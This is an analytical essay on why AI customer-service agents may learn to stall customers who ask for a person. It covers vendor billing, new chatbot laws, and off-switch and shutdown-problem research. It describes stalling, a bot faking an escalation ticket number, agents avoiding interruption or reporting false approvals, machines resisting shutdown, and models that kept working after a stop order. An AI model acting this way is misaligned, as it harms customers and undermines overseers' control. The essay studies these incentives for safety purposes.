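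Suppose that a customer asks for a person and the agent stalls, for example by offering another help article or asking for the order number again. With probability a, the customer gives up. Otherwise the agent transfers the customer after all and incurs the charge. Stalling therefore saves a·c on average. Let H be the average harm that stalling does, in lost time and unsolved problems (H no longer stands for the number of escalations). If the firm records this harm with probability d, stalling pays when

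a·c > d·H

If a = 0.5, c = 6, d = 0.1 and H = 20, stalling saves 3 dollars and adds 2 dollars of recorded harm, so the agent gains 1 dollar. But the agent has actually done 20 dollars of harm to save 3 dollars of staff time. To remove the gain, the firm would have to record at least 15 percent of the harm.

An agent can learn to avoid escalation without anyone intending it. When a customer gives up, the attempt scores well, so training reinforces whatever the agent did.

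The customers who remain after one round of stalling are the more persistent ones. If each round does the same harm, another round is worthwhile to the agent only while the chance that a customer gives up is above d·H/c, which is one third here. If half of customers give up in the first round and a quarter of the rest in the second, the agent would stall once and then transfer.

It is uncertain how quickly real customers give up. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 US adults by Parloa, a vendor of customer-service agents. More than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. What people tell a vendor is weak evidence of what they do, but a value of 0.5 for a few minutes of stalling seems plausible.

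### Waiving the charge

The simplest remedy is to charge the agent for escalations it chooses and to waive the charge when the customer has asked for a person. Stalling then saves nothing and still adds 2 dollars of recorded harm, so the agent does better by transferring the customer at once.

A payment for resolved conversations can undo this. Suppose the agent earns 6 dollars whenever a conversation ends without escalation, and a customer who gives up counts as resolved. The agent now earns 3 dollars on average by stalling, the same amount stalling used to save. Since the recorded harm is 2 dollars in every row of the table, any payment above 4 dollars makes stalling worthwhile again.

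| Arrangement | Average gain from stalling, before harm | Does stalling pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 6 for every transfer | $3 | Yes |
| No charge for requested transfers | $0 | No |
| No charge for requested transfers, payment of 6 for every conversation that ends without a person | $3 | Yes |
| The same, but a check withholds the payment for three quarters of abandoned conversations | $0.75 | No |

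The payment has this effect because the agent loses it by making a transfer. If the agent also earned the 6 dollars when an employee solved the problem, as it would under the conversation-level reward that counts both, it would have no reason to prefer silence to a transfer.

The waiver has a weakness, because an agent that doubts its answer can avoid the charge by asking the customer, "Would you like to speak to a person?" Employees would then get cases the agent could have handled. This is a milder failure than stalling, since the customer still reaches someone, and the firm can limit it by charging for transfers the agent suggested.

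tianpan.co's *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue* describes this kind of overuse. It argues, without measurements, that agents pass on too many cases when escalating costs them nothing. One of its remedies is to make the agent try a clarifying question before it escalates. This is reasonable when the agent is unsure. If a firm applies the same rule to a customer who has just asked for a person, it has made stalling compulsory.

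Existing systems only partly separate the two events. Stoianov and colleagues' reward gave credit for requested handoffs, but less when another attempt had scored better with a written answer, so the agent still had some incentive to answer instead of handing off. Under the fixed transfer rules that Wu and colleagues use, a customer may have to ask more than once, but the developers openly set how many requests are needed, and no reward pushes that number up.

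### What vendors count as resolved

Many vendors of support agents charge for each resolution, so their income depends on how they classify customers who go silent. Sher confirms that Intercom bills for a customer who gets frustrated with an answer from its agent, Fin, and leaves. If Fin detects the frustration and escalates, Intercom earns nothing.

Intercom can charge for a conversation even after the customer has asked for a person. A client can set Fin to collect information before the transfer, and if the customer goes silent at that stage, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges $0.99. If half of these customers dropped out, Intercom would earn about 50 cents per request on average, compared with nothing for an immediate transfer. The client chooses the setting, and the details may help the employee, so the rule doesn't prove that anyone means to stall. The rule is also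 easy to change. Under Fin's published rules for use with other companies' software, a conversation is unresolved, and free, once the customer has asked for a person.

HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* treats the two kinds of transfer in the opposite way to the waiver. A conversation counts as resolved if the agent has given an answer with a source, or performed an action such as a password reset, and no qualifying handoff follows within 72 hours of the customer's last message. A handoff qualifies only if the customer causes it, by asking for a person or by triggering a phrase or guideline the client has set. HubSpot therefore loses a payment if the customer asks for a person in that time, but can still count the conversation as resolved if a manager assigns an employee to it. After the 72 hours, a complaint or a request for a transfer doesn't change the result.

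SparrowDesk (2026) also assumes an issue is resolved when the customer leaves without replying, and Gorgias counts an interaction as automated if the customer needs no human help within 72 hours.

Since May 2026, once a conversation has gone 72 hours without a message, Zendesk has used a language model to read it and judge whether the agent solved the problem. If so, Zendesk counts a verified resolution, which uses up part of the client's paid allowance. If not, it counts a contained resolution, which is free. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* likewise requires a complete answer and a favourable verdict from a language model to count a resolution, although Atlassian does not yet charge for resolutions.

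Such a check could help a great deal. Stoianov and colleagues built a language-model judge of whether a reply addressed what the customer wanted. On 270 replies not used in its development, the judge caught 75 percent of the errors that at least three of five human annotators agreed on. If a firm noticed that share of all errors, the learned threshold would be 0.80 instead of 0.40, and the firm would record 15 dollars of harm from stalling, far more than the 3 dollars stalling saves.

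The judge needed careful work, since it caught only 42 percent with its original instructions. A judge that reads only the conversation will also miss a false answer that sounds right. A vendor that checks its own agent earns more when the agent passes, so clients would do well to check a sample themselves.

Sierra, another vendor, defends this way of charging in *Outcomemaxxing* (2026). It argues that a company paid by the outcome has an incentive to get the job done, while one paid by usage has an incentive to increase usage. The argument is good when both sides can see the outcome, such as a processed claim or a completed mortgage application, but much weaker when the outcome is that the customer stopped writing.

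### Who sets the charge and who bears the harm

Better records solve only part of the problem, because the company decides which harms to count. In the stalling example, a d of 0.1 could mean that the firm sees only a tenth of the harm, or that it sees all of the harm but bears only a tenth, in lost sales, while the customer bears the rest. In the second case, the agent stalls because stalling is profitable, so the firm has nothing to gain from an audit.

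Economists have studied this conflict in call centres staffed by people. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, examine firms that limit how much first-level staff may pay out. A customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager, which takes extra time and effort. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article on this research, describes a call centre whose first-level agents could only offer a replacement or look up an order. They told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the company's US headquarters during business hours. Some callers never did, and the company kept their money.

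In that arrangement, stalling a customer saves the company money on refunds as well as wages. If stalled customers are each owed 50 dollars and half of them give up, the company saves 3 dollars in wages and an average of 25 dollars in refunds per customer. The risk of losing future business limits the temptation to stall, but less so when a contract makes it harder for customers to leave.

Some hassle may be justified because it can deter illegitimate claims, as the University of Minnesota notes in its summary of the study. Someone who made up the story about the blender may drop it when asked for a photograph. But an obstacle that only takes up time screens out people who lack patience or free time, whether or not they are honest. The article on the research cites surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs, and reports that customers with higher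 hassle costs are less likely to escalate.

A trained agent could make this worse by stalling selectively. In the example, stalling benefits the agent whenever a customer's chance of giving up is above one third. If the way customers write gives some indication of that chance, the agent can learn to use it, and the firm couldn't tell from its average figures who was being turned away.

### Signs of stalling in practice

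A direct test would train two copies of an agent, penalize only one for transferring customers who ask for a person, and count how often customers had to ask each copy before it transferred them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence is indirect.

The most detailed data come from Stoianov and colleagues, whose reward discouraged most handoffs. The data show no clear sign of stalling, since requests for a person stayed level and repeat contacts fell. But the gap in repeat contacts between the agent and the older scripted bot shrank from 5.2 percentage points after 48 hours to 2.9 after five days, so part of the early improvement may have come from customers returning later. Average satisfaction was slightly lower with the new agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The older bot may also have stalled customers, which would make it an easy standard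 to beat.

A single case points the other way. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket* reports that Daniel Fisk Bennett needed to change the name on his Facebook page to get paid. After days of messages, he asked for a person, and Facebook's support bot said it was escalating the case and gave him a case number. When he later asked whether it had made this up, the bot said the number was fake and it had not created a ticket. Facebook fixed the problem about a month after it began, while the television station was interviewing him.

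In the model, a false promise of escalation is a very effective stall. The customer stops asking because help seems to be on its way, which raises a, and nobody has a ticket to follow up on, which lowers d. If a rises to 0.9 and d falls to 0.05, stalling saves $5.40 and adds only $1 of recorded harm.

But nothing in the story shows that a charge for escalation caused the reply. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that chatbots learn to satisfy users, and that an invented ticket number satisfies a user who believes it. A bot that could not transfer anyone could give the same reply. The explanation the chatbot in the story gave later is not good evidence either, because a language model can make up a plausible confession as easily as a plausible ticket number.

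Surveys show that many customers get stuck with chatbots, but they don't show why. According to De Ondernemer's *90 procent van de consumenten ergert zich aan chatbots*, nearly 90 percent of respondents to a survey by the Dutch consumers' association said they often ended up in a loop without reaching an employee. Niek Hogenboom, whose company builds support agents, told the magazine that firms decide how many steps a customer must go through before a transfer. He added that many firms still use scripted bots, which repeat their options when a question doesn't fit. Loops caused by a script or a firm's instructions involve no learning from rewards.

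Qualtrics, which sells survey software, found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit. Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, blames companies that measure success by deflecting customers. That may be right, but an agent that isn't very good would produce the same result.

A firm could check whether its agent stalls by following up with a random sample of customers who asked for a person and then went silent.

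### From customers to overseers

In the priced off-switch game, the machine's choice between asking and acting depends only on the difference between what each is worth to it. A charge of 5 for asking therefore has exactly the same effect on that choice as a payment of 5 for acting without asking. The charge encourages the machine to bypass people unless the developer also raises the penalty for doing so.

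Developers can impose a fee only on the bypasses they detect. In the +10/−20 example, a fee of just over 1 was enough to offset a charge of 5. If developers detect one bypass in ten, the fee has to be more than 10. A question, by contrast, always reaches the overseer, so the machine incurs the charge every time it asks.

Unrecorded harm makes the machine even less likely to ask. The machine in the original game shares the human's payoff, so it takes account of harm that nobody notices, whereas a machine that learns from a recorded reward takes account only of harm that is recorded. With a charge of 1 for escalating and a possible harm of 20 from acting wrongly, the machine acts without asking once its confidence exceeds 95 percent. If only a tenth of such harm is recorded, that threshold falls to 50 percent.

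The earlier argument that a charge on questions gives a machine no reason to disable its off switch assumed that the charge applies when the machine chooses to ask, but not when people step in to stop it. That assumption fails at the support desk, because containment counts a transfer the customer demanded like any other. It also fails when a developer scores an agent by the share of tasks it finishes without human intervention. Each interruption then lowers the score, so the agent gains from whatever makes interruptions rarer, such as finishing before the overseer can react or reporting an approval that nobody gave.

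Leaving interruptions out of the score removes this gain, just as the waiver does for requested transfers. But if the agent also earns a reward for finishing the task and loses it when interrupted, it again has a reason to avoid the overseer.

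## Guaranteeing access to a person instead of charging for it

A firm whose agent gains by stalling customers who ask for a person could penalize stalling, with a penalty large enough to offset the cases the firm fails to detect. It could instead set a fixed rule, such as having ordinary program code transfer every customer who asks, so the agent has no choice. Or it could replace any reward the agent loses through a transfer, so that the agent's total reward is the same whether or not the customer asks. California has adopted a rule, and New York City has proposed one.

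### California's fifteen minutes

California's governor signed AB 1609, a law on customer-service chatbots, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). The law applies to businesses with more than 500 million dollars in gross annual revenue nationally (full text in GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). It covers customers whose account address is in California, but not services that have a free option.

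During business hours, such a firm must let customers ask for a person by a common command, a menu choice or a spoken request on every platform where it offers customer service. The firm must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

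The law exempts credit-reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and telephone and water services that comply with the state's service rules. It also excuses failures caused by emergencies, computer outages or other events outside the firm's control. Only public prosecutors can sue, and they can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

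The requirement weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. Successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) set a limit of 5 minutes, then 15, and then required only a good-faith effort to meet the 15-minute limit. A firm meets this test by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so the 15 minutes are closer to a target than a guarantee.

The customer's request triggers the duty. California's law on food-delivery platforms instead requires them, according to Restaurant Dive, to promptly connect a customer to a person when automation cannot deal with the problem. Somebody has to judge whether it can, and an agent that loses reward by transferring has a reason to judge that it can. A request is much easier to verify. But a rule about requests doesn't help a customer who believes a wrong answer and never asks for a person, so the firm still needs a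 threshold for how unsure the agent must be before it escalates.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its rules on 20 October 2026. The National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that they would cover telephone menus and scripted chatbots as well as AI, and might apply to businesses outside the city that deal with its residents. Businesses would have to let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that businesses could not make customers go through more automated stages or justify the request.

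If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could instead explain how to get help from a person, such as by giving its opening hours or taking a message with a deadline for the reply. A business that offered neither option would be presumed to have engaged in a deceptive and unconscionable practice unless it proved otherwise.

The proposal would also forbid advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their problem, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a further one within two years of an earlier penalty. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rules would not cover airlines and national banks because they are under federal jurisdiction. The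 National Law Review considers it an open question whether the rules would cover banks.

None of these proposed rules is in force. The public can comment until 18 December, according to the city announcement in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), and Legal 500 gives the same date for the hearing. The law firm WilmerHale still listed the rules as proposed on 26 November in *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026).

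WilmerHale also notes that businesses would have to keep logs of every covered conversation for three years. This duty may matter more than the fines. California's statute requires no logs, and the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* criticised this gap in an earlier version of the bill.

Logs would help prosecutors punish stalling often enough to make it unprofitable. In the earlier example of customers owed refunds, each stalled customer saved the company 28 dollars in wages and refunds. If every stalled customer counts as a separate violation, a rough calculation suggests that a fine of 10,000 dollars removes that gain once prosecutors punish about one stall in 360. At New York's top fine of 3,500 dollars, they would have to punish one in 125. Both rates are low, but without logs prosecutors have to find cases through complaints,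 and customers who gave up on a chatbot may not bother to complain.

### Obeying the rule in form only

A California firm can offer every customer an appointment the next day, even when its staff are free. Some customers will give up overnight, which saves the firm as much staff time as if the agent had stalled them.

The employee a customer reaches may also be unable to help. According to the National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that employees who must follow a script or lack authority will solve people's problems. California's law requires a natural person who works for the business, but that person need not be able to approve a refund or have read the chat, so a call centre whose first-level staff can only offer replacements would comply.

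Rules about the quality of help are harder to enforce. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. The ban on unhelpful answers raises that question, while the single-step transfer avoids it by letting the customer decide. CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of business groups against the California bill, similarly objected that it was unclear how the attorney general could audit a good-faith effort.

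A rule that firms obey fully has the opposite problem. Suppose five employees can together handle 20 cases an hour, and customers ask for a person 18 times an hour. If a prominent transfer button raises this to 24, the queue grows by four an hour. After eight hours, 32 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than an hour and a half. A customer trying to report that a thief is emptying their account may be stuck behind several who want a password reset, which the agent could have done in a minute.

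The Reason Foundation argued that fixed response times ignore ordinary swings in demand, which are a main reason for using chatbots, and would force firms to hire more staff. It was writing about an earlier version of California's rule, which set a five-minute limit. Firms can now offer an appointment instead, which makes the rule much less rigid but lets them make people wait. A firm could do better by using what customers have already written to put urgent cases first, without making anyone argue for a transfer.

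### When a rule beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman set out a general test in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew every firm's costs could get the same result by charging for a harm or by fixing how much of it to allow. Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator must choose before knowing the costs. A price lets the firm adjust the quantity as its costs change, while a rule keeps the quantity fixed and makes the firm bear whatever it costs.

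Suppose a firm gets about 100 requests for a person each day, and on an average day the best number to transfer is 80. At that point, one more transfer costs 6 dollars and prevents 6 dollars of harm. Each further transfer costs 10 cents more than the last because the firm pays overtime. Every transfer costs 2 dollars extra on the half of days when staff are scarce, and 2 dollars less on the other half.

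The regulator can either fine the firm 6 dollars for each request it fails to serve or require it to serve 80 requests. Under the fine, the firm serves 60 requests on expensive days and 100 on cheap ones. The table compares each policy with the best choice for the day's actual costs.

| Rise in harm with each further request left unserved | Daily loss under the fine | Daily loss under the rule |
|---|---|---|
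| 5 cents | $3.33 | $13.33 |
| 20 cents | $26.67 | $6.67 |

When harm rises slowly, it makes sense to serve fewer people on expensive days, and the fine lets the firm do so. When harm rises steeply, leaving 40 people without help does far more damage than the firm saves. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price is

σ²(m − n) / (2m²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost, m is how fast the cost of one more transfer rises, and n is how fast the harm rises. The rule is better than a charge whenever n is larger than m. Uncertainty about the general level of harm doesn't favour either one, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

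For ordinary refunds, n is close to zero because the fortieth wrong refund costs a shop about as much as the fourth, so a charge is the better tool. The case for a rule is strong when failures build on one another, because harm then rises steeply. For example, an agent that deletes one log without permission may do little damage, but if it goes on to delete the backups and block its operators' access, each step makes the earlier ones harder to undo.

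Weitzman's comparison assumes that the regulator can enforce either policy. A capable machine might find ways around both, so safety researchers have also tried to design rewards that give it nothing to gain by doing so.

### Making the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong proposed one such design, utility indifference, in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). The designer pays the machine exactly what it expects to lose when people intervene. A support agent trained on the earlier reward for whole conversations shows how this works. When it is 95 percent sure of its answer, it expects 8 from answering and 4 from a transfer that an employee resolves:

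- If the customer does not ask for a person: 8 from answering.
- If the customer asks for a person: 4 from the transfer + 4 in compensation = 8.

The agent now has no reason to discourage or encourage requests for a person. But the compensation has to change with the case. At 80 percent confidence, answering is worth 2 and a transfer is worth 4, so the right compensation is −2. If the firm added a flat 4 instead, a requested transfer would be worth 8, and the agent would gain by annoying customers until they asked for a person.

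The payment also works for an overconfident agent because it depends on what the agent itself expects. An agent that is 95 percent sure but usually wrong still expects 8 either way. An ordinary charge doesn't protect against overconfidence, because an overconfident agent stops escalating at a lower charge.

The known flaw is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch, here the transfer tool, working. Suppose the tool breaks, and reporting the fault takes an extra step that lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent expects 8 whether or not the tool works, whatever the customer does. Reporting the fault would leave it with 7.9, so it doesn't report it. It also has no reason to write good handoff notes, because if the notes make the transfer more valuable, the compensation shrinks by the same amount.

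Soares and colleagues recognised this gap. It also extends to other programs the machine builds, because the machine has no reason to make them obey a shutdown command. Nayebi adds that indifference doesn't make a machine honest. Carey's objection to a reward that exactly offsets the loss from shutdown applies here too, since any small benefit from avoiding the button gives the machine a reason to avoid it.

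### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi instead rewards deference and a working switch directly. The agent scores five objectives separately, with weights that decrease from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Objective | Score in one round |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative |
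| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Caution | 0 if the action leaves other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights in that order. Deference comes first if

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

An agent that acts instead of waiting loses 2 points of deference. It can gain at most 2 points of truthfulness, 1 of caution and 2B on the task. Multiplying these points by their weights and dividing by two gives the condition. Similar gaps between the lower weights put truthfulness above caution and the task combined, and caution above the task.

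Suppose task rewards run from −50 to 50 and the weights are 250, 200, 120, 110 and 1. An agent that acts without asking then loses 500 on deference and can gain at most 240 + 110 + 100 = 450 elsewhere, so it waits. The rule is in effect a very large penalty, set above anything the agent could gain by breaking it. This works only because the designer has capped the task reward. If task rewards ran from −200 to 200, the possible gain would be 750, and with the same weights the agent might act without asking.

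Nayebi's first theorem covers one round of the off-switch game in which human and machine have different information. With these gaps between the weights, an agent that maximises the weighted total always waits, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects, and only then does the task as well as it can. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the agent.

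In the File Deletion Game, the best plan was to run legacy code without asking, but Nayebi's agent would ask about both kinds of code. Asking about both lowers the average payoff only if the agent can't tell the user which kind it has, and Nayebi's version of the game allows messages.

Nayebi proves that an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, or defy people and still benefit them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A separate result guarantees that the human doesn't lose on average under two more assumptions: switching off is worth at least zero on average, and the human stops every action that looks worse than switching off, given what she knows. An employee who approves everything that reaches her doesn't meet the second assumption.

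In practice, an agent would have to learn to recognise deference, honesty and side effects from examples. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a violation here too, but it depends on the largest error in any situation, including ones not covered in training. With the weights above, an error of 0.001 in the deference score shifts the total by 0.25, and the theorem then limits the probability of a violation to 15 percent. With an error of 0.01, the limit is above 100 percent and therefore uninformative. A further theorem extends the approach to many steps and to agents that create other agents. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by attackers will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

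A support agent built this way would ask about every refund, even before dropping a hopeless request. In the priced off-switch game, asking every time left the human with an average value of zero when each question reduced that value by 5. So someone has to decide which actions the ranking covers. A shop could apply it to refunds above 500 dollars and leave smaller ones to the escalation charge. But if the limit applied to each payment rather than to the whole order, the agent could avoid asking about a 600-dollar refund by splitting it into two of 300.

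## Where the comparison fails

The refund agent and the machine in the off-switch game face the same inequality, but this similarity can hide differences that matter when applying lessons from the support desk to the oversight of more capable machines.

### Unsure of the facts or unsure of the goal

Better records or reasoning would remove the support agent's doubt about what the customer did, but they might not remove the off-switch machine's doubt about what the human wants. Wängberg and colleagues point out that a machine may be more rational than a person and process data faster, yet still know less about what that person wants.

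A support agent that escalates less as it becomes more competent is behaving well, but the same trend in a more capable machine could be a fault. Suppose a machine gets the facts right 99 percent of the time, and there is an 80 percent chance that its goal matches what the person wants. If the two are independent, its action is right about 79 percent of the time. This is below the usual threshold of 85 percent, so the machine should ask, but it will act if its confidence reflects only the facts.

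A support firm's calibration tests score answers against the firm's own policy, so they take the goal for granted. Such tests would miss cases where an AI system competently carries out actions that nobody wanted. Calibration matters just as much for the AI system, but a test of it has to count those actions.

Preferences, unlike past events, can also change. Asking about the blender doesn't affect whether the customer complained in the second week, but Neth notes that a machine's proposal might change what its user prefers, and that the machine could have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose a booking assistant is 95 percent confident in each of its hotel choices, and its user likes 95 percent of them. It may have learned her taste or gradually shifted it, and a calibration test would give the same result either way.

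The two kinds of doubt overlap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a robot that knows exactly what its overseer wants may lack a fact the overseer has, and so choose an action the overseer knows would be disastrous. Doubt about facts is then a good reason to keep the off switch. But this reason weakens as the robot comes to know everything relevant that its overseer knows, which is when people would most want the switch to work.

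### A score or the human's own payoff

The off-switch machine is designed to share the human's payoff, but a support agent trained by reinforcement learning pursues a score its developers chose and may have no doubt about what that score is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that doubt about a reward doesn't change how an agent acts if the agent can never learn more about that reward, but in the off-switch game the machine can learn from whether the human uses the switch.

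In the +10/−20 example, suppose the overseer errs 10 percent of the time. If she refuses, the chance that the action is good falls from 80 to 31 percent. The expected value of going ahead falls from 4 to about −10.8, so the machine does better to stop. For an agent that treats its reward as settled and learns no new fact from the refusal, the expected value stays at 4. That agent stops only if something else makes it, such as a penalty for ignoring refusals.

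Correct escalation is not evidence that an agent accepts correction. A support agent can escalate exactly the right cases because its developers set the right penalty for escalating, and still learn nothing about its goal when an employee overrules it.

The support agents described earlier learn from recorded scores, but nobody yet knows how to give any machine the human's payoff itself. Carey argues that a machine that defers out of doubt would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Programmers could only approximate this, and every approximation would have to be free of serious errors. If future machines also learn from recorded rewards, the findings about escalation charges and unrecorded errors apply to them more directly than the theorem about waiting does.

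### Taking over or only saying no

An employee who receives an escalated support case usually solves it, whereas the human in the off-switch game can only veto the AI's proposed action. The value of asking her changes if she can do something useful after refusing.

Let a good action be worth g and a bad one −h, and let v be the value of the person's own solution when she rejects the machine's. Asking still costs c, and she never errs. The machine's options are then worth:

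- Acting: pg − (1 − p)h
- Asking: pg + (1 − p)v − c
- Giving up: 0

Asking beats acting when (1 − p)(h + v) is more than c, which gives the threshold

p < 1 − c/(h + v)

In the conversation reward used earlier, a right answer earned 10 dollars, a wrong one lost 30 and an escalation cost 6. An employee who solves the problem also earns 10, so v is 10 and the threshold is still 1 − 6/40 = 0.85. The 40-dollar difference between a right answer and a wrong one consists of 30 dollars of harm that the employee prevents and 10 dollars of value that she creates. An overseer who can only veto prevents the harm but does not create the value.

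| Chance that the agent is right | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who can only veto | Value of asking someone who can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −18 | −3 | 4 |
| 70% | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 82% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 4 |

If the employee can only veto, the agent asks only when p is between 0.60 and 0.80, and below 0.60 it gives up without telling anyone. If the employee can take over, the agent escalates whenever p is below 0.85, including when it has no idea what to do.

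A support agent's readiness to hand over hard cases is weak evidence of whether it would let someone stop it. Much of what the agent gains by escalating comes from the work of the employee who takes over. That gain may disappear as machines become more capable. An employee can finish a refund herself, whereas a person supervising a machine that designs computer chips may be able to reject a design but not produce a better one.

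A smaller charge is also enough to stop the agent from consulting an overseer who has only a veto. In this example, a charge of 7.50 stops all questions to the overseer, while it takes a charge of 10 to stop escalations to an employee who can take over. At a charge of 8, the agent would still escalate to the employee but would never ask the overseer. The warning about excessive charges therefore applies more strongly to oversight than to customer service.

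Designers can narrow the gap by giving the overseer a fallback. If she alone could start an older system that does the job at a value of 4, the machine would ask her over a wider range, from 0.33 to 0.82.

### One conversation or everything afterwards

A transfer ends the agent's part in one conversation, while shutdown ends everything the machine would have done later. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses three theorems to show how this affects a machine that can influence whether people turn it off.

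Suppose a machine has a shutdown button that it can leave alone, try to keep people from pressing, or try to get them to press. The chance of a press is 50 percent if the machine leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 percent if it encourages one. If staying on is worth 100 to the machine and shutdown is worth 60, the expected value is 80 for leaving the button alone, 96 for trying to prevent a press, and 64 for encouraging one. The machine therefore tries to prevent a press. If shutdown were worth more than staying on, it would encourage one.

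Thornley's First Theorem states this without assuming numerical values. Most of its six conditions require only consistent preferences and the ability to think one step ahead. The most disputable condition is that the machine doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

The Second Theorem shows how hard it is to apply the obvious remedy, which is to build a machine that is indifferent to whether it stays on. Imagine a machine that prefers finding more facts, and that can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run, and a short run with four facts to that long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent in at most six. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason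 to influence the shutdown button.

The Third Theorem concerns patience, which a machine needs for any long task. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now, and values a step in which it finds nothing the same as being off. It would then rather find nothing now and 101 facts in the next step than find 50 now and be off in the next step. It would give up all 50 facts to avoid shutdown, and a more patient machine would give up more.

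A simple calculation, not part of Thornley's proof, shows how quickly this grows. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step indefinitely and weights each later step by a discount factor.

| Discount factor | Most the machine would pay now to avoid certain shutdown at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point |
| 0.9 | 9 points |
| 0.99 | 99 points |

A machine with a discount factor of 0.5 would barely choose 101 facts later over 50 now, so it wouldn't be much use for long projects. With a factor of 0.99 it could plan far ahead, but avoiding shutdown would be worth 99 times the reward it gets in one step.

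A support agent trained on separate conversations doesn't consider its score in later ones when it decides whether to transfer a customer. If it is 95 percent sure of its answer, a transfer lowers its expected conversation reward by 4 points. A patient machine would also consider the future reward it would lose if shut down, so the agent's mild response to transfers can't show that such a machine would respond mildly to shutdown. A penalty large enough for the support desk could be far too small for that machine. Retraining raises a similar problem, because a machine retrained to pursue a different goal would do little to advance its current one.

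In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when people ask a machine to shut down. A dog may prefer to keep what it has picked up and still drop it when told to. A request can likewise change a machine's beliefs, because it suggests that carrying on would end badly. If the machine cares about respecting human wishes, the request also changes how it ranks the outcomes, since carrying on would now mean ignoring an order. Thorstad accepts that machines may not always do what people want, but thinks it is a large further step to assume that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

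This is a strong reply for the machine in the off-switch game, which treats requests as evidence about the human's payoff. It is much weaker for a machine that is sure of its score and doesn't value human wishes for their own sake. So how far Thornley's result applies depends partly on what developers manage to train into the machine.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a solution that doesn't rely on the machine caring about people. Developers would train it to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five facts to four in a long run, but would choose at random between any long run and any short one, however many facts each contained. These preferences violate the Second Theorem's assumption that a lack of preference is an exact tie. With some further conditions, they make the machine act as if it were certain that it couldn't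 affect when it is shut down. The training method gives less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and it has worked in simple agents.

Thorstad objects that a machine trained to be neutral about how long it runs can waste opportunities. In one small grid world with two coins, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The neutral agent randomises between the short and long games, however many coins the long one offers. The objection is serious for machines that have to keep themselves running to finish a job, but it matters less where people decide how long the machine runs.

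Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which every option combines a task with a choice to comply with the shutdown instruction or override it. One model can therefore cover both situations, but it must still rank shutdown orders above the task, as theirs does, and a penalty set for a single conversation can't replace that ranking.

### When nobody can force the transfer

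Ordinary program code can force a transfer, as it does in Wu and colleagues' support system. Thornley describes a similar case in which the game-playing program MuZero has no information that people could shut it down and no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Shutdown also depends on the machine's preferences when the machine understands its situation and can interfere.

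Current AI agents usually stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models complied every time. Some kept working beyond what their operators allowed, even after confirming that the order to stop was genuine.

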